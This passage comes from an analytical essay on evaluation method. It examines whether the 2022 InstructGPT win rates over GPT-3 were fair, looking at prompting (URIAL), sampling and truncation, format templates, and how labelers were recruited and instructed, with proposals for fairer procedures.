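Lin and colleagues made the strongest case for prompting. Their method, URIAL, puts a 1,011-token prefix before every query, consisting of a description of a helpful assistant and three fixed examples. The answers in the examples typically open with a greeting, go through numbered points and close with a friendly remark. They tested the method on 1,000 prompts. GPT-4 rated the outputs for 800 of them on five qualities, and ChatGPT rated the other 200 for safety. The table gives the helpfulness ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5.

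| Base model | Headings only | Plain examples | Examples retrieved for each query | URIAL | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 3.05 | 3.32 | 3.98 | 4.22 | 4.10 |
| Llama-2 70B | 3.70 | – | – | 4.72 | 4.50 |
| Mistral 7B | – | – | – | 4.57 | 4.36 |

These results both support and weaken the objection to the 2022 prefix. The quality of the examples matters, since plain ones raised Llama-2 7B's rating by 0.27 and URIAL's raised it by 1.17. But using the same three examples for every query worked better than picking matching examples for each query from a pool of 800,000, so a single prefix can suit a wide range of requests to an assistant. The test contained few of the half-finished documents that GPT-3's customers wrote, so it doesn't show whether one prefix would suit those as well.

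*In-Context Alignment* (Han, 2023) also retrieved examples for each prompt, using a base version of Llama-2 and answers written by GPT-3.5-turbo. URIAL's answers imitate the structure and tone of ChatGPT. Both methods rely on tuned models for examples of what people like, and ChatGPT was not available to copy in early 2022. The results are good evidence that a base model can produce such answers, but weaker evidence that a prompt writer could have found the right examples before RLHF made that style familiar.

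Lin and colleagues also ran a small test in which human judges compared pairs of outputs for 100 prompts. For Mistral, the judges preferred URIAL 20.0% of the time and the tuned model 8.9%, and called 71.1% ties. For Llama-2 70B, the figures were 16.5%, 8.4% and 75.1%. Excluding ties, URIAL won about 69% of comparisons for Mistral and 66% for Llama-2 70B. But if each prompt counts once, fewer than 30 comparisons were decided for each model, so the margins of error are about ±17 and ±19 points. These results suggest that the judges could seldom tell which output was better. By contrast, InstructGPT won 71% of comparisons against GPT-3 with its prefix, though the models, prompts and judges all differed.

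To find out what tuning changes, the same researchers took a tuned model's answers and checked where the base model ranked each token, given the same preceding text. For Llama-2 7B, the two models had the same first choice 77.7% of the time, and the tuned model's token was among the base model's top three 92.2% of the time. The remaining tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "However" or "Thank", and the models differed most near the start of an answer.

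The high agreement may overstate how well the base model would answer on its own, because it was always continuing an answer that the tuned model had begun. That beginning works like a very good prefix. In an answer of 200 tokens, 7.8% is about 16 tokens, and a single one near the start can decide whether the model answers at all. The test does support the view that many of a base model's failures are failures to start an answer.

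#### A harder test of the same prompt

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tried URIAL on more models, including the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI let them use for research. They used MT-Bench, a set of questions with follow-ups for which GPT-4 scores the answers from 1 to 10, and no people judged the outputs.

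| Model | First question: base with URIAL | First question: tuned | Follow-up: base with URIAL | Follow-up: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL beat the tuned version on first questions for only two models, Llama-2 70B and an early Mistral 7B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used in their own tests. From Llama-2 to Llama-3, the score of the 70B base model with URIAL barely changed, while the tuned version gained 1.59 points. Tuning had apparently improved a great deal between the two releases, so we can't infer from either set of results how large InstructGPT's lead over a well-prompted GPT-3 would have been.

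Base models prompted with URIAL are especially weak on follow-up questions, because URIAL's examples contain only single exchanges. Extending the examples to two exchanges raised Llama-3.1 8B's score on follow-ups from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the tuned model's 7.73. Most customer prompts in 2022 were not chats, so the scores for first questions are more relevant here.

Zhao and colleagues also tried 100 candidates for a fourth example, kept the best, and repeated the process for a fifth and a sixth. Llama-3.1 8B's score on first questions rose from 6.95 to 7.61, then 7.77, then 7.81. The search closed about 65% of the gap to the tuned model, and most of the gain came from the first added example. But they chose the examples using the test questions themselves, which exaggerates the benefit. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate test, the model's win rate with the same prompts rose from 7.3%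 to 8.6%, then fell to 8.2%.

A poor prefix can make a base model perform worse than it would with no prefix, and so look weaker than it is. With no examples and sampling settings that suited it, the base Mistral 7B scored 6.52 on first questions. Adding three questions with their matching answers raised the score to 6.99, and adding the answers alone raised it to 6.94. Pairing the questions with answers from unrelated categories lowered the score to 4.13. These results fit the idea that examples mainly show what kind of text to produce.

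The fairest comparison in the study gave prompting and fine-tuning the same examples. On first questions, they did about equally well for Mistral with up to 50 examples. For Llama-3.1 8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 to match prompting's best score. Prompting stopped improving after 10 to 30 examples, while fine-tuning kept improving and was much better on follow-up questions. InstructGPT had tens of thousands of training prompts, far more than fine-tuning needed to match prompting in this experiment.

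Later research extended the comparison to small models and to languages other than English. *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (2025) describes URIAL as highly sensitive to the choice of examples, but Lin and colleagues found almost no change when they swapped in three different examples. These findings are compatible because Lin and colleagues replaced one carefully written set with another, while the large losses appear when the examples are badly matched.

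### Instruction data in pretraining

All of these later experiments used newer base models than GPT-3, and the term "base model" has become less precise. *Position* (2025), a paper on the pitfalls of testing base models for reasoning, defines a base model as one with no training after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. But it also lists synthetic datasets among the usual pretraining material and notes that some developers end pretraining with a separate phase on a smaller, specialized set of text.

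Some pretraining data now consist of requests and answers. *Instruction Pre-Training* (2024) describes a method in which one model writes instructions and responses based on ordinary documents. The developers then pretrain a new model on the documents and the added text together. The new model is a base model by the usual definition, since it has only learned to predict the next token, but it has seen many requests followed by answers. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) says that including instruction data in pretraining "is becoming common".

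This can bias a comparison in two ways. If a base model has already learned to answer requests, the gap between it and the tuned version understates the total contribution of instruction data, because both models benefit from some of that data. URIAL's success on a recent model also may not show that GPT-3 could have done as well with a better prompt, because the recent model may have had training that GPT-3 lacked. The problem resembles the training on test tasks that Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt describe, except that it begins before the developers call the model finished.

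One safeguard is to repeat an experiment on a model whose training data are known. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* includes OLMo, whose developers did not intentionally put any instruction data into its pretraining, and reports similar conclusions for OLMo and for a stronger model. Pretraining data can still contain instruction-like text unintentionally, since ordinary web pages include plenty of questions with answers.

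Some recent base models still don't behave like assistants. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, shows a 3B base model from the Ministral 3 family continuing an instruction as if it were a passage of text. The label "base" doesn't establish whether a model needs a prefix, so this should be tested for each model.

### A fairer procedure

A better test would give both models the same chance to benefit from prompting, and would show how much each one needed it.

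1. Sort the prompts by task, and set some aside for developing prefixes. Nobody should use the final test prompts for this.
2. Fix a search budget in hours and in number of candidates, and give the same budget to both models. The 2022 competition at one hour per author, repeated for each of the ten categories of customer request, would have taken 20 hours.
3. Have people who know base models write prefixes for each task as well as one general prefix. Report the two separately, because a real system can use task-specific prefixes only if it knows which task the user has in mind.
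4. Choose the winners by human judgments on the development prompts, or with a scorer that neither model trained against.
5. Record the best score after each round of the search. If it is still rising when the budget runs out, the result is a lower limit on what the base model can do.
6. State what is known about instruction data in the base model's pretraining.
7. Report the bare and prompted results side by side, with the same test prompts in every comparison.

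| Base model | Tuned model | What the win rate describes | Result in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | Bare prompt | What people get when they type plain requests | 85% |
| Best prefix | Bare prompt | The choice between writing a prefix and using a tuned model | 71%, after a short search |
| Best prefix | Best prefix | What each model can do with equal help | Not reported |

Without that result, it is unclear whether a prefix would also have improved InstructGPT, by indicating the length and detail a task called for, or interfered with a model that already answered plain requests.

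## Sampling, stopping and formatting the outputs

Even with a good prompt, a base model can write a sound answer and then spoil it by continuing. The output labelers see therefore depends partly on how randomly the software picks each token and where it ends the text.

### Why a base model keeps going

An output ends when the model produces an end-of-text token, when the software applies a stopping rule, or when the text reaches a length limit. During pretraining, the end-of-text token marks the ends of documents, so a base model learns to produce it where a document would probably end. Few documents end after one answer; in an interview, for example, the interviewer speaks again.

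Supervised fine-tuning normally puts the end-of-text token straight after each example answer, which teaches the model to stop there. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT's example answers to customers' prompts had a median length of 39 tokens. They limited responses to 1,000 tokens, so a GPT-3 output that ran to the limit would be about 25 times as long as the median example answer.

### The printed samples

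The paper includes outputs from the 175B GPT-3 and the 175B InstructGPT for twelve prompts. The researchers chose the prompts to illustrate particular behaviors but did not select among the outputs.

GPT-3 replied to the French frog request with three story assignments, about a child curious about the games of the gods, a young man's adventure in a distant era, and a child whose imaginary friend lets him travel through time. The themes stay close to the prompt, as they would on a worksheet of related exercises. A Swedish version of the request also produced exercises, including one about the reader's future wife.

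Another prompt was a question about why it is important to eat socks after meditating. GPT-3 wrote a new question about what socks can teach, answered it in the voice of a sage, and then added another question and answer. InstructGPT answered the original question but accepted its false premise and credited several theories to "some experts". Ouyang and colleagues caution that these samples do not fully reflect GPT-3's ability to answer questions, because they had not prompted it to do so.

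GPT-3 appears to make no attempt at the task in seven of the twelve samples. This proportion doesn't estimate how often it failed in the test, because the researchers chose the prompts to make a point. The samples are more useful for showing that GPT-3 fails in different ways, and that only some of its failures come from not stopping.

### The sampling settings

Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature T, the software picks a token with probability proportional to p^(1/T), where p is the probability the model gives it. At T = 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and at T = 0 it always picks the most likely token. If one token is six times as likely as another at T = 1, it is about thirteen times as likely at T = 0.7.

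| Outputs | Temperature | Stopping rule besides the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Printed samples | 1 for InstructGPT, 0.7 for GPT-3 | Not stated |
| Automatic benchmarks | 0 for all models | First line break |
| RLHF training | 1 | Not stated |
| Outputs that labelers compared | Not stated | Not stated |

The last row, on the published win rates, is the only one with no information. Ouyang and colleagues explain that they used a lower temperature for GPT-3's printed samples because it performs poorly at high temperatures, and that this slightly disadvantages InstructGPT. If they also used these settings for the outputs that labelers compared, the choice of temperature favored GPT-3. If they ran both models at T = 1, GPT-3's outputs were probably worse than they would have been at a lower temperature.

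### Where to cut

A stop sequence is a string chosen in advance that ends the output as soon as the model produces it. Chatbots built on GPT-3 needed one. A typical chat prompt in the paper labels each speaker's lines and ends where the assistant should reply. After the reply, GPT-3 is likely to write the human's next line too, unless the software uses the human's label as a stop sequence.

The paper doesn't say whether the researchers used such stop sequences on customers' chat prompts. If not, labelers may have seen a reasonable reply followed by an invented conversation that no user of the finished chatbot would have seen. For chat prompts, even the delivery claim depends on whether stop sequences were used.

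A rule that works is much harder to find for other tasks. The table applies the paper's benchmark rule, a cut at the first line break, to some of GPT-3's printed samples.

| Request | GPT-3's full output | What the cut would leave |
|---|---|---|
| A story in French about a frog | Three writing assignments | One writing assignment |
| The reason for eating socks after meditating | Two new questions with answers | One new question |
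| A description of code that finds prime numbers | An accurate two-sentence description, then a long walkthrough | The accurate description |
| The cause of an "anxiety lump" in the chest | Opening remarks, then an article with headings and lists | The opening remarks |

The cut fixes only the description of the code, and it would make an InstructGPT output worse. When a prompt asked for a shopping list based on a recipe, InstructGPT first wrote the recipe's missing baking step and then gave the list on the lines below. After the cut, labelers would have seen the baking step but not the list.

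Cutting at the first complete answer avoids this damage, but someone has to decide where the answer ends. A person who knows what a good answer looks like can make a rambling output look more concise than the model made it. The cut can also remove mistakes, such as the claim later in GPT-3's code walkthrough that the square-root function returns a prime number. If labelers judge InstructGPT on everything it wrote and GPT-3 only on its best opening, the comparison is biased toward GPT-3.

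Truncating outputs is fair to both models if researchers fix the rule before they see the test outputs, apply it with software, and use it on both models. Whether to truncate depends on the claim. For a capability claim, truncation removes a distraction. For a delivery claim, researchers should truncate only where a real product would. For the tuning claim, they should report results with and without truncation, because tuning also trains a model to stop at the right point.

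A hypothetical example shows how much run-on text could affect the win rate. Suppose GPT-3 never attempts the task on 30% of prompts, answers and then runs on for 20%, and answers cleanly for 50%. Suppose also that InstructGPT wins every comparison in the first group, 95% in the second and 72% in the third, which gives 30% + 19% + 36% = 85% overall. If cutting off the extra text made the run-on answers as competitive as the clean ones, InstructGPT's win rate would fall to 30% + 0.70 × 72%, or about 80%. Labelers had instructions to mark down rambling answers, so a large difference in win rate between the second and third groups is plausible.

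### Separating failed attempts from weak answers

Ouyang and colleagues use the labelers' yes-or-no ratings to chart the share of outputs that attempt the correct instruction. They report that InstructGPT did so more often than GPT-3, but don't give the rates in the text.

Let f be the share of prompts on which the base model makes no attempt, and assume it loses all of those. If the tuned model wins a fraction q of the remaining comparisons, its overall win rate is W = f + (1 − f) × q, so

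q = (W − f) / (1 − f).

With a hypothetical failure rate of 30%, an overall win rate of 85% gives q = 0.55/0.70, or 79%. The gap in log-odds falls from 1.73 to 1.30, so failed attempts would account for about a quarter of it.

| Prompts GPT-3 does not attempt | InstructGPT's win rate on the rest | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83% | 1.61 |
| 30% | 79% | 1.30 |
| 50% | 70% | 0.85 |
| 70% | 50% | 0 |

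These win rates are minimums for each failure rate, because a failed attempt by GPT-3 can give InstructGPT at most one win. InstructGPT also fails sometimes, and allowing for this raises its win rate among real attempts. Suppose that it fails on 10% of prompts, independently of GPT-3's 30%, that a failed attempt always loses to a real one, and that each model wins half of the cases where both fail. InstructGPT would then need to win 90% of the comparisons between two real attempts.

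The published chart gives a rough upper limit on f. Its scale, which covers all the models at each size, has marks from 60% to 90% and none at 50%. GPT-3 therefore attempted the correct task on more than half the prompts, which rules out the last row of the table. Even if f were 50%, InstructGPT would have won at least 70% of the comparisons in which GPT-3 attempted the task, or 64% at the low end of the error bar. This assumes that the ratings and the direct comparison cover similar prompts. If they do, GPT-3's failures to attempt the task cannot explain all of InstructGPT's lead.

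This doesn't settle what GPT-3 could do with better prompts. It probably attempted the prompts with clearer cues, so its results on those may not predict how it would do on the others. GPT-3 can also give a good answer and then add an unwanted interview, in which case it loses for a reason that has little to do with the answer's content. The researchers could calculate the exact win rate among real attempts, since the same labelers rated each output and then ranked it against the rest.

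### Templates and benchmark scores

Research on mathematical reasoning has since tested the effect of format on base models more directly, but it measures the accuracy of answers rather than labelers' preferences.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave six base models 500 competition-style math questions. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each response tried to answer the question or only continued the text, regardless of quality. They compared the bare question with two templates that put fixed wording around it. The R1 template introduces a conversation between a user and an assistant, and the Qwen template uses the markers of Qwen's chat models. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with the R1 template. The Qwen2.5 models answered most often with no template, and in that case they answered every time.

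The choice of template also had a large effect on accuracy. The table gives average scores on five math benchmarks, in percent.

| Format | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Four worked examples | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| R1 template | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Question alone | 33.1 | 38.2 |

The same 7B model scored 0% or 38.2%, depending on a few lines of text around the question. Worked examples helped GPT-3 in 2022, but these models did worse with them than with the question alone. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers pretrained the models on questions joined directly to their answers, so any template makes the prompt less like the format used in training.

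A bad template for the base model can inflate the apparent benefit of later training. Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5B model further with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. With suitable training questions, it reached about 40% whichever template they used. That was about 32 points above the base model's score with the R1 template, but about 7 points above its score with the bare question. Most of the 32-point gain came from reversing the drop that the template had caused.

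This kind of error has affected published results. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models. Most reported starting scores well below those the same models had received from Qwen's developers or on standardized tests. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when tested properly. Chandak and colleagues argue that researchers could have matched such gains without training by using the right format, the recommended temperature and a better way to find the answer in the output. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) likewise concludes that many recent claims in this field are too optimistic and fail under careful retesting.

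Format does not explain every gain, however. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports large improvements in accuracy across varied base models and describes them as "a genuine enhancement". *Mirage or Method* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes conflicting conclusions about reinforcement learning to how well the model already fits the task. A result from one family of base models may therefore not hold for another.

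We can't assume that these effects are the same size in the 2022 win rates. An automatic grader may give no credit to a correct answer in an unexpected format, while a labeler can usually find it. A labeler may also object to a page of invented dialogue after the answer, which wouldn't affect an automatic score based only on the first line.

Format can distort a tuned model's score too. On DROP, the test of reasoning over paragraphs, Ouyang and colleagues report that the 175B InstructGPT scored 15.2 without worked examples and 33.3 with them, while GPT-3 scored 27.5 and 35.3. DROP scores an output by its overlap with a short reference answer, so a correct answer loses points if it is written as a full sentence. InstructGPT's much larger improvement suggests that the examples mainly showed it the expected answer format.

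Forcing both models into one format therefore does not guarantee a fair comparison. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) reports that GPT-4o judged seven tuned models' responses to be much worse under simple format constraints. In a closer look at eight prompts, responses written without bullet points kept 89% of their original length but only 58% of their claims. The sample is small, but the result is a reason to let each model write in its usual format and remove the bullet points afterward.

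## Choosing and instructing the labelers

The result of comparing two models' outputs depends on who judges them and what instructions those people follow. The people who judged InstructGPT in 2022 came from the team that had helped train it, so its high win rate could partly reflect that team's taste.

### Who the labelers were

The researchers hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labeled data. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked model outputs, wrote answers to sensitive prompts, and listed the topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. The cutoffs were soft, and the final choice was partly subjective.

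Screening is sensible for a job that involves offensive text and detailed instructions. But a test of agreement with the researchers can't distinguish a careless candidate from a careful one who prefers different answers, so the screening also brought the labelers' preferences closer to the researchers'.

Nineteen labelers answered a voluntary survey. About three quarters were under 35, nearly 90% had a university degree, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each) and American (17%). Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the labelers do not represent the full range of people who will use the models.

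Age can affect these judgments. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) analyzed comparisons by 23,404 people in the US and UK, who each chose a topic and talked with two anonymous models at once. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places out of 28, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model ranked second among British participants aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those over 55. The researchers work for Prolific, which recruited the participants, so they have a commercial interest in showing that careful recruitment matters.

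Many of the 28 models were so close that a slight difference in the labelers' taste could move one several places. A lead of 85% to 15% is much harder to reverse. The 1.3B InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3 with a prefix could be small, so the labelers' age is a more serious concern for that comparison.

### What the instructions rewarded

Labelers judged whether each output was helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful output followed the user's intention in clear language, without rambling or repeating the question. In borderline cases, labelers had to choose the output they would rather receive from a "customer assistant who is trying to help you".

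This is the job InstructGPT was trained to do. GPT-3's three extra story assignments are plausible as the continuation of a worksheet but useless as a reply from an assistant. In part of the test on sentence openings, labelers instead rated whether they would be surprised to find the continuation on the internet. GPT-3 might have done much better on the customer prompts under that standard.

The assistant standard is appropriate for claims about assistants. For example, a company choosing a model to answer customers should ask which answers people want from an assistant. But the standard cannot show that InstructGPT is a better language model in general, because it gives no credit for predicting text that an assistant wouldn't write.

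The instructions were broader than the phrase "customer assistant" suggests. They told labelers to treat a prompt such as the first line of a story about a frog named Julius as a request to continue the story, so GPT-3 could win by continuing the text, as it was trained to do. They also penalized some of InstructGPT's tendencies. If a question had a false premise, the output was supposed to correct it instead of calling the answer unclear. InstructGPT broke this rule when it began its reply about eating socks by claiming that there was no clear answer.

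Another instruction may have had the opposite effect. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to reward "epistemic humility", meaning openness about uncertainty. They suspect that this taught InstructGPT to hedge even when a question has a clear answer. If labelers followed the same instruction in the final test, they could have rewarded hedging again. The paper prints an excerpt of the final instructions, which does not include this one, and links to the full document.

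### The circle from training to judging

The circularity in the 2022 test developed in three steps.

1. The researchers wrote the instructions, chose labelers who tended to agree with them, and answered the labelers' questions in a shared chat room.
2. The labelers produced the example answers and rankings that trained InstructGPT, directly and through the reward model.
3. Labelers from the same team compared InstructGPT's outputs with those of other models.

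Any preference the team shared could affect all three steps. If its members liked cautious closing remarks, the reward model would learn to score them highly, InstructGPT would learn to add them, and the team would then prefer InstructGPT's answers. The win rate would rise even if nobody else liked the remarks.

The labelers' preferences also influenced the other models, to different degrees.

| Model | How the labelers' preferences influenced it |
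|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Not at all |
| GPT-3 with prefix | The reward model chose the prefix from four candidates |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN or T0 | The reward model chose which version to test |
| Supervised baseline | Labelers wrote the example answers, and the reward model chose the final version |
| InstructGPT | Labelers wrote the example answers, and the reward model scored its outputs throughout RLHF |

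The final ranking followed the same order, with the prefix and the FLAN and T0 models ranked about equally. We would expect this result if training on human preferences makes models more helpful in general, but also if it only fits them to one team's preferences.

Using the reward model to choose the baselines did not bias the test toward InstructGPT, because it favored versions that the judges would like. The researchers trained the supervised model for 16 passes through its data, even though it began to get worse at predicting unseen example answers after one, because its reward score and human ratings kept improving. A more conventional choice would have given InstructGPT a weaker opponent. But picking the best of a few versions of a model changes its outputs much less than RLHF does, and InstructGPT's RLHF ran for 256,000 prompt-and-response episodes.

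The final judgment also came from people, not the reward model. RLHF can produce outputs that a reward model overrates, but a labeler who reads them won't necessarily make the same mistake. The circularity is therefore mainly a problem for preferences that the labelers really held but other people might not share.

### How well the 2022 checks address it

Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of labelers from the same vendors, who had produced no training data and did not take the screening test. They report that these held-out labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labelers did, and conclude that the models "aren't simply overfitting" to the people who trained them. This is good evidence that the result did not depend on the screening or on the quirks of a few individuals.

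The researchers also divided the training labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the group left out with 69.6 ± 0.9% accuracy, and the choices of the groups they had trained on with 72.4 ± 0.4%. Guessing would give 50%, so about 88% of the models' gain over chance (19.6 of 22.4 points) carried over to the group left out. The models therefore did not depend heavily on individual labelers' tastes, but this test cannot reveal a bias shared by all five groups, which had passed the same screening and used the same chat room.

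The instructions also changed between InstructGPT's training and its final evaluation, in which labelers preferred its outputs. Labelers put helpfulness first when they ranked outputs for training, but in the final evaluation they generally put truthfulness and harmlessness first. They could still choose a much more helpful output if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the stakes were low.

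However, the new rules were not a very hard test for InstructGPT. On tasks that called for using only information from the prompt, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, so putting truthfulness first probably helped it. The emphasis on harmlessness may have mattered little, because most kinds of harmful output that labelers recorded were too rare to show significant differences between models.

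None of these checks used labelers from outside the two vendors or instructions written outside OpenAI. The researchers describe no separate instructions for the held-out labelers, who presumably applied the same assistant standard. If that standard led labelers to overvalue some feature of InstructGPT's answers, it would have affected both groups, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

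### Agreement between labelers

Ouyang and colleagues report that training labelers agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time and held-out labelers 77.3 ± 1.3%. The higher agreement among held-out labelers is surprising because they were not screened. It may be because the groups judged different pairs, since labelers agree more when one output is clearly better. Most of the training comparisons were between outputs of supervised models, which would often have been close in quality.

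Suppose one output in each pair is generally preferred, and each labeler independently picks it with probability a. Two labelers then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Agreement of 72.6% gives a = 0.84. The majority of three labelers would pick the generally preferred output 93% of the time, and the majority of five 97%.

Some of the disagreement arises because people are inconsistent in their own judgments. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an experiment in which ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in only 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, and in some cases people may have switched to a tie rather than to the other response.

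Random labeling errors can't explain InstructGPT's lead, because they pull win rates toward 50%. If labelers pick the wrong output 10% of the time, a model that is better on 94% of prompts will win only about 85% of comparisons. The published win rate may therefore understate the share of prompts on which people generally prefer InstructGPT's output.

Consistent differences in taste are harder to detect because most of the 2022 comparisons had only one labeler each, for reasons of cost. A tuned model would have a win rate of 85% if all labelers preferred it on the same 85% of prompts, or if 85% of labelers preferred it on every prompt and the rest never did. A company should choose a model for each task in the first case and for each user in the second. Having two labelers judge each comparison would distinguish the cases, since they would always agree in the first but only 0.85² + 0.15²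 = 74.5% of the time in the second.

### Guessing what the user wanted

Labelers saw a customer's prompt but not the product or project it was for. They had to infer the customer's intent and skip prompts where the task was very unclear. They marked the intent as unclear for 7.9% of the test prompts.

High agreement between labelers doesn't show that they guessed correctly what the customer wanted, because they can all make the same wrong guess. The assistant standard makes some wrong guesses more likely. A customer testing a generator of writing exercises might want more exercises like the one in the prompt, while a labeler following the instructions would expect the model to complete the exercise. We don't know how often this happened, but such mistakes would tend to favor InstructGPT.

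Labelers who have detailed information about a user can still struggle to judge responses on that user's behalf. Annotators in *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) judged code-related responses from the viewpoint of an invented user with stated preferences. They found it hard to tell whether a response met technical preferences they did not share or fully understand.

### Recognizing a model by its manner

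Removing model names from the outputs does not guarantee a blind test. *InterPol* (2026) shows that software can identify an anonymous model from its text alone, and an experienced labeler may be able to do the same. The 2022 training labelers had written example answers and ranked many outputs from tuned models. They could easily have told InstructGPT's direct reply from a list of new questions by GPT-3.

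Recognizing which kind of model wrote an output biases the result only if it changes the labeler's judgment. A labeler who rejects a list of questions because it doesn't answer the prompt is judging the output properly. But labelers who know which type of output the researchers are trying to produce may favor it in close cases. Ouyang and colleagues report no test of whether this happened.

*Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) describes a design that could be adapted to check whether recognizing the tuned model biases judges. Annotators saw an AI-written answer beside one from a real user of an online platform, and separately marked which looked more human and which they preferred. In a comparison of base and tuned models, judges could first state their preference and then guess which output came from the tuned model. The guesses alone would not prove bias, because better outputs may also be easier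 to recognize. A stronger test would label the outputs with model names at random and measure how much a false name changes the win rate.

### Ratings against rankings

The way judges record their preferences can also affect the result. Most of the 60% disagreement between ratings and rankings that Bansal and colleagues reported involved ties. In 45% of their 500 human comparisons, one method produced a tie and the other a winner, often because two responses had received the same score. The two methods favored opposite responses in only 14.2%.

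Bansal and colleagues measured agreement between people by giving half credit when only one side called a tie. By that measure, a person's ranking agreed with the majority of three other people 62.7% of the time. The same rule gives 63.1% agreement between the study's ratings and rankings. Switching between rating and ranking therefore produced about as much disagreement as switching people, although the comparison is rough because the first figure uses a majority vote.

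Their finding about models trained and judged by the same method is more relevant to the 2022 test. They trained one reward model on ChatGPT's ratings and another on its rankings, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca-7B, a small tuned model. People compared the chosen answers with those of a stronger OpenAI model on 553 instructions. When people ranked the answers, the reward model trained on rankings raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people rated them, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively.

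InstructGPT was also both trained and evaluated on rankings, so it may have had a similar advantage. However, the evidence for the effect is weak. If there was one comparison per instruction, the gap between 11.2 and 5.3 is barely significant, and the gap between 4.3 and 5.0 is well within the margin of error. The order of the models was also similar in the 2022 ratings.

People use rating scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgments, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. Direct comparison has a practical advantage because a strict judge is equally strict with both outputs.

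*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the two approaches with 51 lawyers and 30 legal tasks. An AI model wrote answers at three levels of quality, and the lawyers either chose between two answers or scored each answer against a detailed checklist. Direct choices favored the answer meant to be better 66.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% for checklist scores. They also took less than half as long. But the answers meant to be better were usually longer. In a follow-up that reversed which answer was longer, Yang and colleagues estimated that about 66% of the direct choices' advantage over chance was associated with length. Longer legal answers may be more thorough, so this is not necessarily bias. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that wordy or assertive answers swayed AI judges more in direct comparisons than in separate scoring.

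### A fairer panel

The judges should have no part in training either model, and someone other than the models' developers should recruit them. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) describes such an arrangement. A separate team recruited 46 contractors, handled all contact with them, and could exclude people only for reasons unrelated to the measures under test. It excluded one person, and including that person's 14 reviews would have changed the main result from 72.4% to 72.3%. But the researchers still wrote the questions and guidelines. In a comparison of base and tuned models, an outside group should write a second set of instructions, so that any difference in win rate between the two sets would show how much the result depends on the wording.

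Some of the judges should be the customers who wrote the prompts. They could compare two unlabeled outputs for their own request, and outside labelers could then judge the same pair. The difference between the customers' and labelers' judgments would measure the error from guessing a user's intention. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) similarly collects evaluations from the person who took part in a conversation and from three outsiders. Customers may favor a style they already know, so the test should include users of both models.

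For a fixed number of labels, the win rate is most precise when each prompt gets only one, as the 2022 researchers chose. With B labels in total and k per prompt, the variance of the win rate is (k × V_p + V_l)/B, where V_p is the variance between prompts and V_l is the variance between labelers judging the same prompt. This is smallest when k = 1. A good compromise is to collect one label for most prompts and five for a random subset, which would show whether disagreements come from random error or lasting differences in taste.

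Judges should also answer separate questions about whether each output attempts the task, which is more accurate, and which they would rather receive. The last answer gives the overall win rate, and the others help to explain it. The prompts must suit the questions, though. Petrova and colleagues found that participants called a tie 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety, but only 10% of the time on the overall winner. Many everyday conversations probably gave them little basis for judging safety, so testing it requires prompts that could realistically lead to an unsafe answer.

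## How length, format and tone affect preference

Labelers can see at a glance how long an answer is, whether it uses a list and how sure it sounds, but checking whether it is true may take several minutes. Labelers with many comparisons to do therefore have a reason to rely on length, format and tone, which training can easily change.

### Real and apparent help

A long answer from a person usually took more effort than a short one, and people who sound sure of a subject often know it. These cues are less reliable for a language model, because it can write three hundred words as easily as thirty and state a false claim in the same tone as a true one.

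But style can also help the reader. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, and a longer answer may contain a warning that a shorter one leaves out. One way to tell real help from apparent help is to ask whether judges would keep their preference after checking the facts and using the answer. They would probably still prefer the numbered recipe, but probably not a single thought spread over five bullet points. A confident tone saves time when the answer is right, but it makes errors harder to catch.

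### Confident answers and missed errors

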